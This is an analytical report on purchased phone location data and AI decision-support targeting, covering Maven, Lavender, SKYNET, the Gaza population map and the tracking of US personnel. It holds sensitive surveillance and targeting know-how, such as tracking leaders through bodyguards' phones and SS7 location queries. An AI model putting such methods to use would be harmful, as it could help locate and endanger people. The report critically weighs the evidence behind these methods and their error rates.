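Tau writes that spy agencies once collected advertising data by tapping internet cables. This became harder after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, exposed such methods in 2013 and companies responded by encrypting more of their traffic. The agencies could then replace some of the lost data by buying it.

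Bought data is also easier to share. Tau notes that it came with fewer restrictions on use inside the government than secret intercepts did. It should be easier to share with allies as well, because a purchased record does not reveal which cable or network an intelligence service has penetrated. A seller's licence may still forbid this, and no exchange between allies is documented for any of the purchases above. Sharing within one government is better documented. The DIA received data that another agency had bought, and a Hungarian security service distributes its Cobwebs tools to partner agencies.

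The most disputed argument is that buying data is less intrusive than collecting it in other ways. Nobody has to break into a phone or listen to a call, and the data is on the market whether or not the government buys it. Senator Tom Cotton, who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, made a version of this argument at the March 2026 hearing, saying that if anyone else can buy the data, the FBI should be able to buy it to find a child molester or a cartel leader. He compared this to police searching rubbish left at the kerb, which the law allows.

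Buying location data differs from searching discarded rubbish because people know they have put out their rubbish, while few users of a weather app know that their data may reach a government. A purchase also covers everyone in the file. Intercepting one commander's phone leaves his neighbours alone, but searching the purchased data for his street returns their phones as well. According to Biometric Update, the declassified report that quotes the DIA's paper warned that such data could identify every person at a protest. Buying looks less intrusive than bulk interception, which also sweeps up bystanders, because it usually yields no conversations, but it looks more intrusive than a warrant for one phone.

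## How AI systems combine location data with other intelligence

Location records become more useful to an army when analysts can compare them with satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports. Joining records from different sources into one account of a person, object or place is known as data fusion, and analysts used to do much of it by hand. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel, estimated in March 2026 that they had once spent 97 percent of their time getting data together and 3 percent analysing it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

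Cukor was the founding director of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone footage that nobody had time to watch. Google worked on it until 2018, when it withdrew after its employees protested. Palantir, a data analysis company, took over and built the Maven Smart System, or Maven. It is an AI decision-support system, which finds, ranks or describes possible targets for a human to decide on. By September 2026, all the US combatant commands, which direct American operations around the world, were using Maven, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

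### From data feed to strike

Maven starts with feeds from sensors and databases. Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024. The Washington Post's *Pentagon leverages AI in Iran strikes amid feud with Anthropic* attributes that number to a talk that year by Rear Admiral Liam Hulin, now the command's deputy director of operations. Industry sources told CSIS that the number has since grown significantly. The number of sources is a poor guide to the amount of data, because one source could be a single radar or a database fed by thousands of sensors.

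The feeds arrive in different formats, so the software has to convert their records to a common form, with comparable entries for place, time and type of object. It then has to work out which records describe the same object or person. Maven's rules for matching records are not public, but any such system can easily match two intercepts that contain the same phone number. Matching is harder without a shared identifier, because the software has to rely on place and time.

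Suppose a radar detects a truck at 10:02, and an advertising record puts a phone 300 metres away at 10:00. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in two minutes, so the phone could have been in it. But so could any other phone within two kilometres, which in a city may mean tens of thousands. If the same phone and truck are detected together again 50 kilometres away, the match is much more convincing. A wrong match can do more harm than a missing one, because analysts' beliefs about the phone's owner then carry over to the truck.

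The result appears on a map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a 2026 book about Project Maven, told the Carnegie Endowment that the original idea was a white dot that users could click to get a target's coordinates. A dot is easy to act on, but a position accurate to 5 metres looks the same as one accurate to 500 metres unless the designers show the difference.

Other models look for targets in the images. When a computer vision model recognises an object such as a tank or an aircraft, Maven draws a yellow box around it. It draws blue boxes around friendly forces and no-strike sites such as schools and hospitals. According to DeepLearning.AI's summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time in tests that Bloomberg reported in 2024, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The Brennan Center adds that Maven's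 accuracy with tanks fell to 30 percent in snow. The models have probably improved since. These figures measure how well Maven identifies objects in images, and no comparable figure is public for matching a phone to a person.

Detecting an object correctly does not establish whether it is a target. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, in Syria. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which draws on Manson's book, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men. A survivor, who lost an arm, said they were farm labourers on their way home from work, but the US military rejected his account. If he was telling the truth, the software detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in judging why it was there.

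Since late 2024, users have also been able to query Maven in ordinary language through Anthropic's model Claude. The Pentagon moved to replace Claude in 2026 after a dispute over limits on its use. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can process thousands of detections and find patterns in them over time.

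Accounts differ on how much Claude contributes to choosing targets. Two people told the Post that as the military planned for Iran, Maven, "powered by Claude," suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes Claude as an interface that coordinates Maven's other parts and does not recommend targets. A longer version by the same analyst, Forecast International's *AI in Iran*, acknowledges that this description of Maven's structure is somewhat speculative. Both accounts could be right if Claude was presenting targets that older models had found.

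A language model can also leave out information that an analyst needs. A summary might give a commander's address without mentioning that it is based on a single phone record that is 19 hours old and accurate to 65 metres. Unless the system shows those details with the address, the reader has no reason to doubt it.

Finally, a human selects a target and a weapon. In Pentagon demonstrations, the user clicks on a detected target and Maven compares the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it by distance, fuel and time. The user picks one, orders the strike and watches the result in the same software. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said this work used to require eight or nine systems. According to a Guardian report cited by The Decoder, the software also assesses the legal grounds for a strike.

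### Does Maven use bought location data?

Maven could do all of this without data brokers, and the list of its feeds is not public. The claim that it uses phone locations goes back at least to Bloomberg's February 2024 report. DeepLearning.AI's summary of that report lists "location data from mobile devices" among the inputs Maven can integrate. This describes a capability rather than confirmed use, and the data could have been intercepted rather than bought.

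Aviation Week's *NORTHCOM Transitioning To Maven Data-Sharing Platform*, written after Palantir won a $480 million contract in May 2024, reports that Maven would combine satellite images, "geolocation data" and communications intercepts. Because the article lists geolocation data separately from intercepts, the data may come from another source, but that source could be a drone or a ship's transponder.

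The earliest public statement that Maven uses information from data brokers appears to be the Brennan Center's explainer of 12 March 2026. The explainer names no broker, quotes no official on the point and does not specify whether the information includes location data. Brokers sell many other kinds of information, so the statement could be correct even if Maven has never received phone location data from one.

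Other descriptions from the same period do not mention brokers. The Post lists satellites, surveillance and other intelligence, while Klare's account of Stanley's talk lists radar signals, satellite and drone images, electronic communications and "other sources". Because both lists are open-ended, they are only weak evidence against the Brennan Center's account. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote in *Beyond Targeting* (July 2026) that AI decision-support systems can take in "commercially procured information feeds". They were describing such systems in general, and the phrase would also cover satellite images bought from a company.

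Some circumstantial evidence suggests that Maven uses commercial phone location data. The US military buys such data, and Maven is meant to combine whatever data the military has. Sierra Nevada was one of the companies that contributed to Maven, and its subsidiary nContext sold data to the Navy. But Sierra Nevada also makes aircraft and sensors, so its work on Maven may have had nothing to do with phones.

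Phone location data of some kind probably reaches Maven. It is plausible that some of it is bought, but this is unconfirmed, and no public evidence connects a broker's records to a target that Maven helped select in Iran.

### What the speed figures measure

The best-known figure for Maven's speed comes from Central Command's fact sheet on the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which lists "Targets Struck: Over 1,000", according to IANS's *US blitz hits 1,000 Iran military sites*. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But the figure counts targets that American forces struck, so it doesn't measure how many Maven found.

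Many of the targets struck on the first day were probably on target lists before the war. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the operation followed months and in some cases years of planning "against this particular target set", according to the U.S. Department of War. The hundreds of targets that Maven reportedly suggested during the planning may have been a large or small part of the first day's total. That total also depended on how many aircraft and missiles were ready to attack.

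The pace afterwards fits this explanation. Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) gives Central Command's total for the first 48 hours as over 1,250, so the second day added only about 250 if both counts used the same method. By early April, American forces had struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026) reports that Caine said 4,000 of these were "dynamic" targets engaged in real time. That rate, about 105 a day, is a better guide to what faster software might have added, although American forces could strike targets at short notice before Maven existed.

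Manson told GZERO Media (2026) that Maven could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them. CSIS attributes the claim of a fivefold gain to an anonymous official whom Manson interviewed. The actual campaign involved far fewer than 5,000 strikes a day. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

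Another widely repeated claim is that Maven lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco wrote that the corps, using roughly 20 people, had matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people that dealt with urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Probasco's study draws on interviews with soldiers, officials and contractors and on a visit to an exercise, but it cites no source for the comparison and does not define "performance". The corps developed Maven in exercises that ranged from simulations to live fire at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell worked in a war. The figure of 20 also excludes people elsewhere who keep the system running, including staff from at least 21 companies that helped build it. The comparison is good evidence that Maven saves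 a great deal of labour, but the evidence behind it does not support a ratio as exact as a hundredfold.

Neither figure includes an error rate, and a system that proposes twice as many targets but gets half of them wrong has not improved targeting. Evidence from real operations is scarce. Shabibi studied Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017, and found that civilian harm rose afterward, with no evidence that the software had reduced it. This doesn't show that Maven caused the harm, because the military has not disclosed which strikes Maven supported.

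### Why two signs from one phone count as one

Combining sources can make a system much more accurate, but only if the sources make different mistakes. Suppose an army is looking for 1,000 fighters in a population of 1,000,000. It uses a sign, such as repeated visits to known weapons storage sites, that flags 90 percent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

The sign flags 900 fighters, but it also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 other people, or 9,990. Only about 8 percent of the people it flags are fighters, even though the sign seems accurate.

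Now suppose the army adds a second sign of the same quality and keeps only the people whom both signs flag. The result depends on how the two are related:

| Evidence | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two independent signs | 810 | About 100 | 89% |
| Two signs that share some errors | 810 | 999 | 45% |
| Two signs from the same phone record | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |

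The same calculation is shorter with odds. Before any evidence, the odds that a person is a fighter are 1 to 999. A sign that is 90 times as likely to appear for a fighter as for anyone else multiplies those odds by 90, to about 1 to 11. A second, independent sign of the same strength raises them to about 8 to 1. If the second sign only repeats the phone record behind the first, the odds stay at about 1 to 11.

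Two signs are independent if a civilian wrongly flagged by the first is no more likely than other civilians to be wrongly flagged by the second. This is hard to achieve. A driver who delivers food near weapons stores might look suspicious in both phone records and drone footage, because both record the same journeys. In the table's third case, a civilian wrongly flagged by the first sign has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly flagged by the second, instead of 1 percent, which cuts the share of correct flags from 89 to 45 percent.

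Data fusion can hide this problem. A phone's position, an alert about its unusual movements and a language model's summary of both look like three pieces of evidence, but all depend on data from one phone.

The starting population matters just as much. If analysts apply the same sign to 10,000 people they already suspect, 1,000 of whom are fighters, it flags 900 fighters and 90 others, so about 91 percent of its flags are right. Location data is therefore much safer for checking people whom analysts have identified by other means than for searching a whole population for suspects.

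### SKYNET, a search of a whole population

The NSA tried such a search in Pakistan. Slides that The Intercept published in 2015 describe SKYNET, a program that used machine learning to look for al-Qaeda couriers in the records of about 55 million phones. It scored each phone on its movements, call patterns and habits such as swapping SIM cards. The records came from Pakistani telephone companies. How the NSA got them is unclear, but nothing suggests that it bought them from a data broker.

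The slides report that the best version wrongly flagged 0.008 percent of phones at a setting that missed half of the known couriers. Across 55 million phones, that would be about 4,400 false flags. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, a hypothetical figure, the program would have found 500 of them, and about 10 percent of its flags would have been correct. An earlier version had a false alarm rate of 0.18 percent, which would mean about 99,000 false flags.

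Even these rates may be too favourable. The NSA had only seven known couriers for training and testing, according to Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* (2016). With so few, one unusual courier could change the result a lot. The phone with the highest score belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whom the slides label a member of al-Qaeda. Zaidan denied being a member. His work included interviewing militants, so his travel and calls could easily have resembled a courier's.

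The title of the Ars Technica article suggests that the program led to killings, which the slides do not show. Martin Robbins replied in the Guardian in 2016 that the slides describe a search for couriers who might lead the NSA to al-Qaeda's leaders, not a method for choosing whom to kill. He was right that no public document connects a SKYNET score to a strike. A list that is 90 percent wrong can still be useful to analysts who investigate each name, but it would be indefensible as a list of targets. No public document shows how thoroughly the NSA investigated the names.

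### Human review and deference to the machine

The US military says its officers provide this further check. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, according to Defense One.

Critics worry about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Manson told GZERO about an army artillery targeter who was sceptical of Maven at first, came to trust it, and then found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. Klare reports that Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, said approval could become "a mere formality".

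Soldiers do not always defer to software. According to Lawfare's review of Manson's book, some of Maven's first users, who were in special operations, found it useless and disconnected it. More than half of its detections were wrong at the time. As the software improves, users have more reason to trust it but get less practice catching its mistakes.

The targeter's story is one anecdote, and a high acceptance rate would not prove that reviewers are careless, because they should accept most of a good system's suggestions. A better test would be to insert known false targets and count how many the reviewers reject. The Pentagon has not published results from such a test for Maven.

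Targeting staff may also have too little time for each decision. Probasco reports that army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to reject targets. If all 20 members of a targeting cell shared the decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a missile launcher in an empty field, but it is not enough to find out who was carrying a phone, unless someone has done that work beforehand.

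More time would not help a reviewer catch an error if the reviewer has only the information that the software used. A preliminary inquiry into the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, found that outdated intelligence still showed the building as part of a military base. Location data can mislead a reviewer in a similar way when a phone has changed hands. Every record from the phone may be accurate, but the reviewer can discover that someone else has it only from evidence that does not depend on the phone, such as a recent sighting of the intended target.

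## Phone data in Israeli strikes in Gaza, Lebanon and Iran

Israel's strikes since October 2023 are the best-documented case of targeting that combines phone data and AI. Most of the phone data appears to have come from interception, hacking or networks that Israel controls. No public evidence shows that Israel bought location data for any of the strikes described below, although LinkedIn profiles suggest that some of its soldiers have trained on Webloc.

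### Three systems in Gaza

Israel controls Gaza's telephone networks, so it can tap and track phones there without a broker, as Kingsley (2024) reported in the New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*. The phone data in the Gaza cases is therefore best classed as intercepted.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas-led fighters killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The same day, the Israeli military authorised mid-ranking officers to strike even the lowest-ranking fighters and to risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The air force struck much of its list of vetted targets within days, and intelligence officers used software to find more.

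For +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), the Israeli-Palestinian news site interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers about this software. They described three systems.

The Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack. According to The Washington Post, it draws on hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks for signs of tunnels, rockets and other targets. Aviv Kohavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said that analysts had produced 50 new targets a year in Gaza before the system and that it produced 100 a day.

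Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software learns from data about known members and looks for similar people in the rest of the population. Much of this data comes from phones. The Post reports that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed their phone number or address. Civilians also often change numbers and addresses during war.

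The tool Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people already marked as targets and alerts an officer when a target enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does this, but did not confirm how it works.

Officers also used phones to check who a target was. Kingsley describes software that compared a phone's location with its owner's home address. When the two roughly matched, the system recorded the owner's calls, and Arabic-speaking soldiers listened to them. In the most careful cases, officers hacked the phone to hear who was nearby, and sometimes to learn how many floors the target had climbed. They often lacked the time to do this for low-ranking fighters.

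### The error rate and the 20-second check

The widely quoted error rate of 10 percent comes from a check that intelligence staff made about two weeks into the war. According to +972's sources, they examined a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about 90 percent of them. The military then let officers use Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people, which would include about 3,700 mistakes at that rate. The rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so it already accounts for how rare fighters are in the population.

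A sample of that size is normally accurate to within three or four percentage points. The checkers' definition of a correct identification is a bigger source of doubt. They were checking for affiliation with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same definition, some of the people they counted as correctly identified were not fighters. The error rate also depends on the score at which the army treats someone as a target. A senior officer, identified only as B., said the army attacked people with lower scores on days when it ran short of targets, which would normally lead to more mistakes.

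B. also said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that it was a man, because the groups' military wings have no women. He could check this by listening to the person's voice, but that would not reveal whether a fighter had given his phone to his son or brother, which B. said caused most of Lavender's mistakes.

Other units took longer, and the Post reports reviews lasting from three minutes to five hours. Its sources said the army at first required two pieces of intelligence from humans to confirm a Lavender prediction, then only one when the war began, and that some soldiers used none. Kingsley found that some officers confirmed a man as a militant only after hearing him talk about his role in Hamas, while in other units a listing in Lavender was enough. The 20-second figure is therefore evidence that the system allowed reviews that short, but not that they were typical.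 RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that such hurried checks probably result from a mix of automation bias, fatigue and pressure to approve many targets.

The Israeli military rejects much of this account. In a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It says analysts must examine every target independently and that the military has no AI system that predicts whether someone is a terrorist.

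The officers were describing what happened in practice, so the rule on independent checks may well exist. The denial that any system makes such predictions is harder to accept. In a 2023 lecture, an officer who led AI work at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described software that rates people by how similar they are to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. Human Rights Watch believes the software was either Lavender or another tool built on the same technology.

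### The map of a million phones

Israel also used phone data to estimate how many civilians were still in an area. On 13 October 2023 it ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza and followed their departure on a live map. The map divided Gaza into 620 sectors and, according to reports that Human Rights Watch cites, covered more than a million phones. Gaza's telecommunications ministry had counted 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions before the war, so the map would have covered nearly all of them.

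Officers showed the map to journalists as evidence that they were trying to protect civilians. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes the control room in Beersheba. On its screens, green marked zones that up to 75 percent of residents had left, and blue marked zones in the south where up to three times the normal population was sheltering. An Israeli official said the evacuation orders had saved lives.

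The military used the same counts to estimate how many people a strike on a building would endanger. Software compared phone and Wi-Fi use in a sector with prewar levels, and officers usually assumed that each building had emptied at the same rate as its sector:

people expected in the building = prewar residents × share of the sector's residents still there

If 20 percent of people remained in a sector, a house with ten prewar residents would count as holding two. Officers did not always check whether this was true of the house they were about to bomb.

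On 16 November 2023, Israel struck a house on the edge of Gaza City in what it said was an attempt to destroy a tunnel. Sixteen members of the Malaka family had lived there before the war. If 20 percent of the neighbourhood's residents had remained, the formula would have given an estimate of about three people in the house. According to two brothers who survived, 52 people were inside because relatives had moved in, and at least 42 died. Phone reception had failed across Gaza several hours earlier, so a search for the residents' own phones might have suggested that the house was empty.

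Human Rights Watch objects that cell towers are unlikely to show exactly where a phone is, and that power cuts and damage to the network made the data worse. Placing a phone in the wrong sector makes one sector's count too low and another's too high, but the total for Gaza is still correct. A phone with a dead battery is missing from every count, so after Israel cut Gaza's power lines and the only power station stopped working, the count could fall even in a sector that nobody had left.

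The starting population figures may also have been wrong. Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be the system's data in the source code of the military's evacuation website, and the figures were consistent with a ten-year-old census. More than a quarter of Gaza's people were born after that census, according to Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics*.

Estimates could also be out of date by the time of a strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer linked to Islamic Jihad seven hours after officers had last checked where he was and who was with him. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

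The Israeli military did not address the New York Times' questions about the model. It told the Post that its AI tools had "minimised collateral damage and raised the accuracy of the human-led process". Just Security expects the military to argue that it could not get better intelligence in the first weeks of the war and that a rough estimate was better than none. That may have been true in some cases, but the argument weakened as warnings accumulated. From November 2023, senior American special operations officers repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate, and Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians.

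The method was still in use in 2025. In +972 Magazine's *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty in order to bomb*, two intelligence sources said the army was bombing homes in areas marked green, which by then meant that no more than 20 percent of people remained. One said the part of Khan Younis where he was working was marked green although its houses were clearly occupied. The military rarely counted the dead after a strike, so its officers were unlikely to discover how wrong the estimates were.

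### The killing of Ahmad Turmus

Israel does not run Lebanon's telephone networks, and the source of the phone data it uses there is less clear. The case most often linked to AI is the killing of Ahmad Turmus on 16 February 2026, which Nabih Bulos of the Los Angeles Times describes in *Inside Israel's AI targeting system*.

Turmus, 62, was a liaison between Hezbollah and the residents of Talloosah, a village less than three miles from the Israeli border. His family described him as a former fighter who now did administrative work. He switched off his smartphone the day before his death and left it at home when he went to a meeting in a nearby village. Soon after he returned and switched it on, an Israeli officer called and asked whether he wanted to die with those around him or alone. He answered "alone," left the house and drove off. Two missiles hit his car less than 30 seconds later.

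Relatives' accounts differ on some details. Family members told Bulos that they had pleaded with Turmus to escape and that his wife came in as he was leaving. In L'Orient-Le Jour's *The Israeli army called a man in Tallousa on Monday, then killed*, one of his sons said that Turmus was at his uncle's house and denied reports that his wife and children had tried to stop him.

Israel acknowledged the killing. It called Turmus a liaison officer who was helping to restore Hezbollah's military infrastructure, in a statement quoted in *Israeli operations in Lebanon against Hezbollah* (FDD's Long War Journal, 2026). Hezbollah claimed him as a member and gave him a military funeral. The quoted passages mention neither phones nor AI.

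The account of how Israel found Turmus comes largely from an AI specialist who spoke to Bulos anonymously. The specialist had worked with defence firms until he raised concerns about the use of such systems in Gaza. He said drones had probably filmed Turmus's face and car, and could have imitated a cell tower to track his phone. These are inferences about what Israel could do, and nothing in the article indicates that he had seen the file on Turmus. Bulos writes that an algorithm picked Turmus, but also that nobody knows what moved him from surveillance to the kill list.

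The specialist also said that much of the data such systems use is "'scraped' from commercial platforms" and mobile networks, or comes from allied intelligence agencies and informants. This is the closest any account of these strikes comes to describing purchased location data, but scraping usually means copying data automatically, often without payment. A commercial platform could also be a social network as easily as an advertising exchange. The remark is therefore weak evidence that Israel buys location data, and it doesn't show that Israel used any purchased data against Turmus.

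Mounir Shehadeh, a retired Lebanese general, described hacking instead. He told Bulos that Israel had been able to get into Lebanese databases of phone subscribers and vehicle registrations for two decades. Such access would help Israel link a phone number to a name, but it does not show how Israel located Turmus that day.

The call shows that Israel had Turmus's number, but not that it found him through his phone. The timing of the call could mean that he revealed his location by switching on the phone, but the officer could not have reached him on it while it was off, and his family said a drone had been circling over him all day. The source of any location data in this case is unknown.

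### Civilians whose phones look like a fighter's

One of Turmus's sons was a Hezbollah fighter who died in early 2024, and another was injured when Israel blew up Hezbollah members' pagers that September. Software that rates people by their connections could have flagged Turmus because of his sons, whatever his own role was.

Vasja Badalič, a criminologist in Slovenia who has studied metadata-based targeting, told Bulos that software can mistake relatives, or people who work in propaganda or finance, for combatants because they have "similar communication patterns". Phone records often don't show why people are in touch. A fighter's brother may sleep in the same house and call the same cousins. A civil defence worker may go to one bombed site after another and speak to the same local officials as a Hamas commander.

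Officers who worked with Lavender told +972 that it sometimes made such errors, marking police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who shared a name and nickname with a fighter. The training data could make this worse. If designers label civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in that data, other civil defence workers will resemble the system's examples of operatives. Collecting more of the same kind of phone data would not correct the labels.

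An Israeli reservist told the London Review of Books that in the first weeks of the war, people connected to Hamas's military wing had thrown away their phones and gone underground. Civilians would therefore have made up a larger share of the people still using phones.

B. defended the software on other grounds, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. A grieving soldier may well be a poor judge, but people had also decided whom to call an operative in the software's training data. Another intelligence source argued that verifying a junior militant was not worth an officer's time, and accepted that some attacks would hit the wrong person. Tolerating these mistakes does not make it any easier to tell a fighter from his brother using phone data.

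### Guards' phones and Iran's leaders

In Iran, Israel used the phones of people around its targets to find the targets. On 16 June 2025, the fourth day of a 12-day war, Israel bombed a meeting of President Masoud Pezeshkian and other senior officials. Only those attending knew its time and place. According to The New York Times' *Targeting Iran's leaders, Israel found a weak link*, Israel found the meeting by hacking the phones of bodyguards waiting outside.

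Sasan Karimi, a former Iranian government official, said in the report excerpted by Daily Alert (2025) that senior officials and commanders did not carry phones but their guards and drivers did. The Times of Israel's *Israel targeted top Iranian leaders by hacking, tracing their bodyguards' phones* reports that Israel also used this method to track nuclear scientists.

Ynet's *The weak link* reports that the findings came from an Iranian intelligence inquiry and that Israeli sources confirmed most of them. Confirmation from both sides makes the account more credible, but both had reasons to emphasise the phones. Israel could be protecting informants, and careless guards are less embarrassing for Iran than traitors near the top. On the available evidence, the phone data was hacked.

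Iran then restricted its guards' use of phones. Israeli officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Israel targets Iran's leaders with lethal expertise using new AI platform* said in March 2026 that this was only a temporary setback, because guards still check their phones after their shifts. The officials also described a new, classified AI platform that searches data from Iran for clues to its leaders' movements. Israel had hacked street cameras, payment systems and the central hubs that route Iran's internet traffic, and had recruited informants inside the regime.

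The officials spoke anonymously about a programme they had reason to praise. They gave no error rate and did not explain what the platform contributed to any particular strike. Israel killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, on 28 February 2026 after learning that a meeting planned for that evening had moved to the morning. The officials did not say how Israel learned this, and an informant could have reported it without help from AI.

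In early March, Israel bombed a building in Qom where it expected dozens of clerics to be choosing Khamenei's successor. The clerics had met online instead. An Israeli defence official said the strike was meant to prevent the meeting, not to kill those attending.

### What bought data could replace

A state without Israel's access to phones and networks could do some of these tasks with bought location data:

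| Task | What Israel reportedly used | What bought location data could do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target's home | Phone locations and home addresses | Often find it, if the data includes the target's phone |
| Find people linked to a known fighter | Calls, chat groups and phone locations | Show who goes to the same places, but not who calls whom |
| Find leaders through their guards | Hacked phones | Reveal guards' homes and regular meeting places, but rarely a meeting in progress |
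| Learn when a target comes home | Live phone tracking | Show it only if the phone loads an ad and the buyer gets the record at once |
| Confirm who is carrying a phone | Intercepted calls and hacked handsets | Offer clues from the phone's routine, but no voice or face |
| Estimate how many people remain in a district | Nearly every active phone in Gaza | Give a rough estimate from a small, uneven sample |

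PlanetRisk may already have used purchased location data to track Vladimir Putin through his staff. Banning phones at work would not fully prevent this kind of tracking. A guard who opens an app with ads after his shift may create a location record near the place he just left. The meeting he was guarding may be over by then, but the record would help a buyer find the next one if the leaders met there again.

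To build a system like Lavender from commercial location data, a buyer would need to know which phones belonged to confirmed fighters. The buyer would also have to do without calls and chat groups and rely mainly on where phones had been. That would make relatives even harder to tell apart, because two brothers who live together have similar location records even if only one of them ever calls a commander.

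Purchased location data would also be a poor basis for a map like the one of Gaza. The number of devices in the commercial file for Boston was only about 9 percent of the area's population. In Gaza, few people had internet access during the war, and an app cannot request an ad without it. A cell tower can count a phone without an internet connection, but neither method works when the phone's battery is dead.

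A buyer of commercial location data would find it hardest to replace the check on who has the phone. Israeli officers could listen to a target's calls, but by B.'s account they still bombed people who were carrying someone else's phone. Commercial location data doesn't include calls, so a buyer would need a camera, an informant or some other source to identify the person before a strike.

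## The tracking of US forces during the 2026 Iran war

A state that cannot hack its enemy's phones as freely as Israel hacked Iran's has more reason to buy location data or query telephone networks. There is fairly good evidence that adversaries tried both against American forces in the Middle East in 2026, but much weaker evidence that these attempts led to a strike.

### What Central Command told Congress

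The best evidence is Central Command's written statement of 14 April 2026, which became public on 28 May. Senator Wyden had asked whether the command had received reports of adversaries using commercial location data to target US personnel in the region. It answered that it had received several reports about "adversary exploitation of commercial location data to target or surveil US personnel".

Wyden asked only about targeting, but CENTCOM added "or surveil" in its answer. Surveillance can include a foreign intelligence service following soldiers to recruit or blackmail one, with no attack planned. CENTCOM did not separate surveillance from targeting, so it is possible that few or none of the reports concerned a planned attack. It also did not name a country or give dates. Sherman thinks the adversary was probably Iran, because it was fighting the United States, and otherwise China or Russia.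 This is a sensible guess, but it is based only on motive and ability.

A threat report is a warning that can turn out to be wrong. CENTCOM evidently took these threats seriously, since it wrote that a team called the Threat Fusion Cell had tracked them and passed them to the staff who protect its troops. It also circulated assessments of adversaries' ability to use commercial location data for targeting, but those could have been written without evidence that anyone had done so.

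Fourteen members of Congress wrote in a letter of 28 May that the Pentagon had "confirmed" that adversaries were exploiting the data to target Americans (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2026). They tied the reports to Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. CENTCOM had confirmed only that it received reports, and its answer did not mention the operation, so some of the reports may be older than the war. The lawmakers asked for more information but did not get it, according to Satter.

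The word "commercial" describes where the data came from, but not how the adversary got it. The adversary could have bought it through a front company, hacked a broker or, like the German journalists, obtained a free sample. Some of the data may also have come from sources other than phones. Wyden also asked whether government vehicles in the region were sending their locations to their manufacturers, and CENTCOM referred him to the individual military services.

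### Blocked queries on Gulf networks

Evidence from telephone networks is more detailed but concerns a different kind of data. In July, the Financial Times' *US military smartphones targeted through roaming and ad tech* (2026) reported that mobile networks in the Middle East had blocked a wave of SS7 queries, the messages operators use to ask one another where a phone is. The queries were for particular phones that were roaming. They began in February, before the war, and continued into its first days, according to L'Orient Today's *Tehran allegedly tracked US phones in the Middle East*.

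The records came from the Mobile Surveillance Monitor, a research project. NDTV's *How Iran Used Data Roaming, Ad Tech To Track US Military Personnel* reports that Gary Miller, the Citizen Lab researcher who co-wrote *Bad Connection*, founded the project. He is also the main expert quoted on what the records mean, so his interpretation is well informed but not independent.

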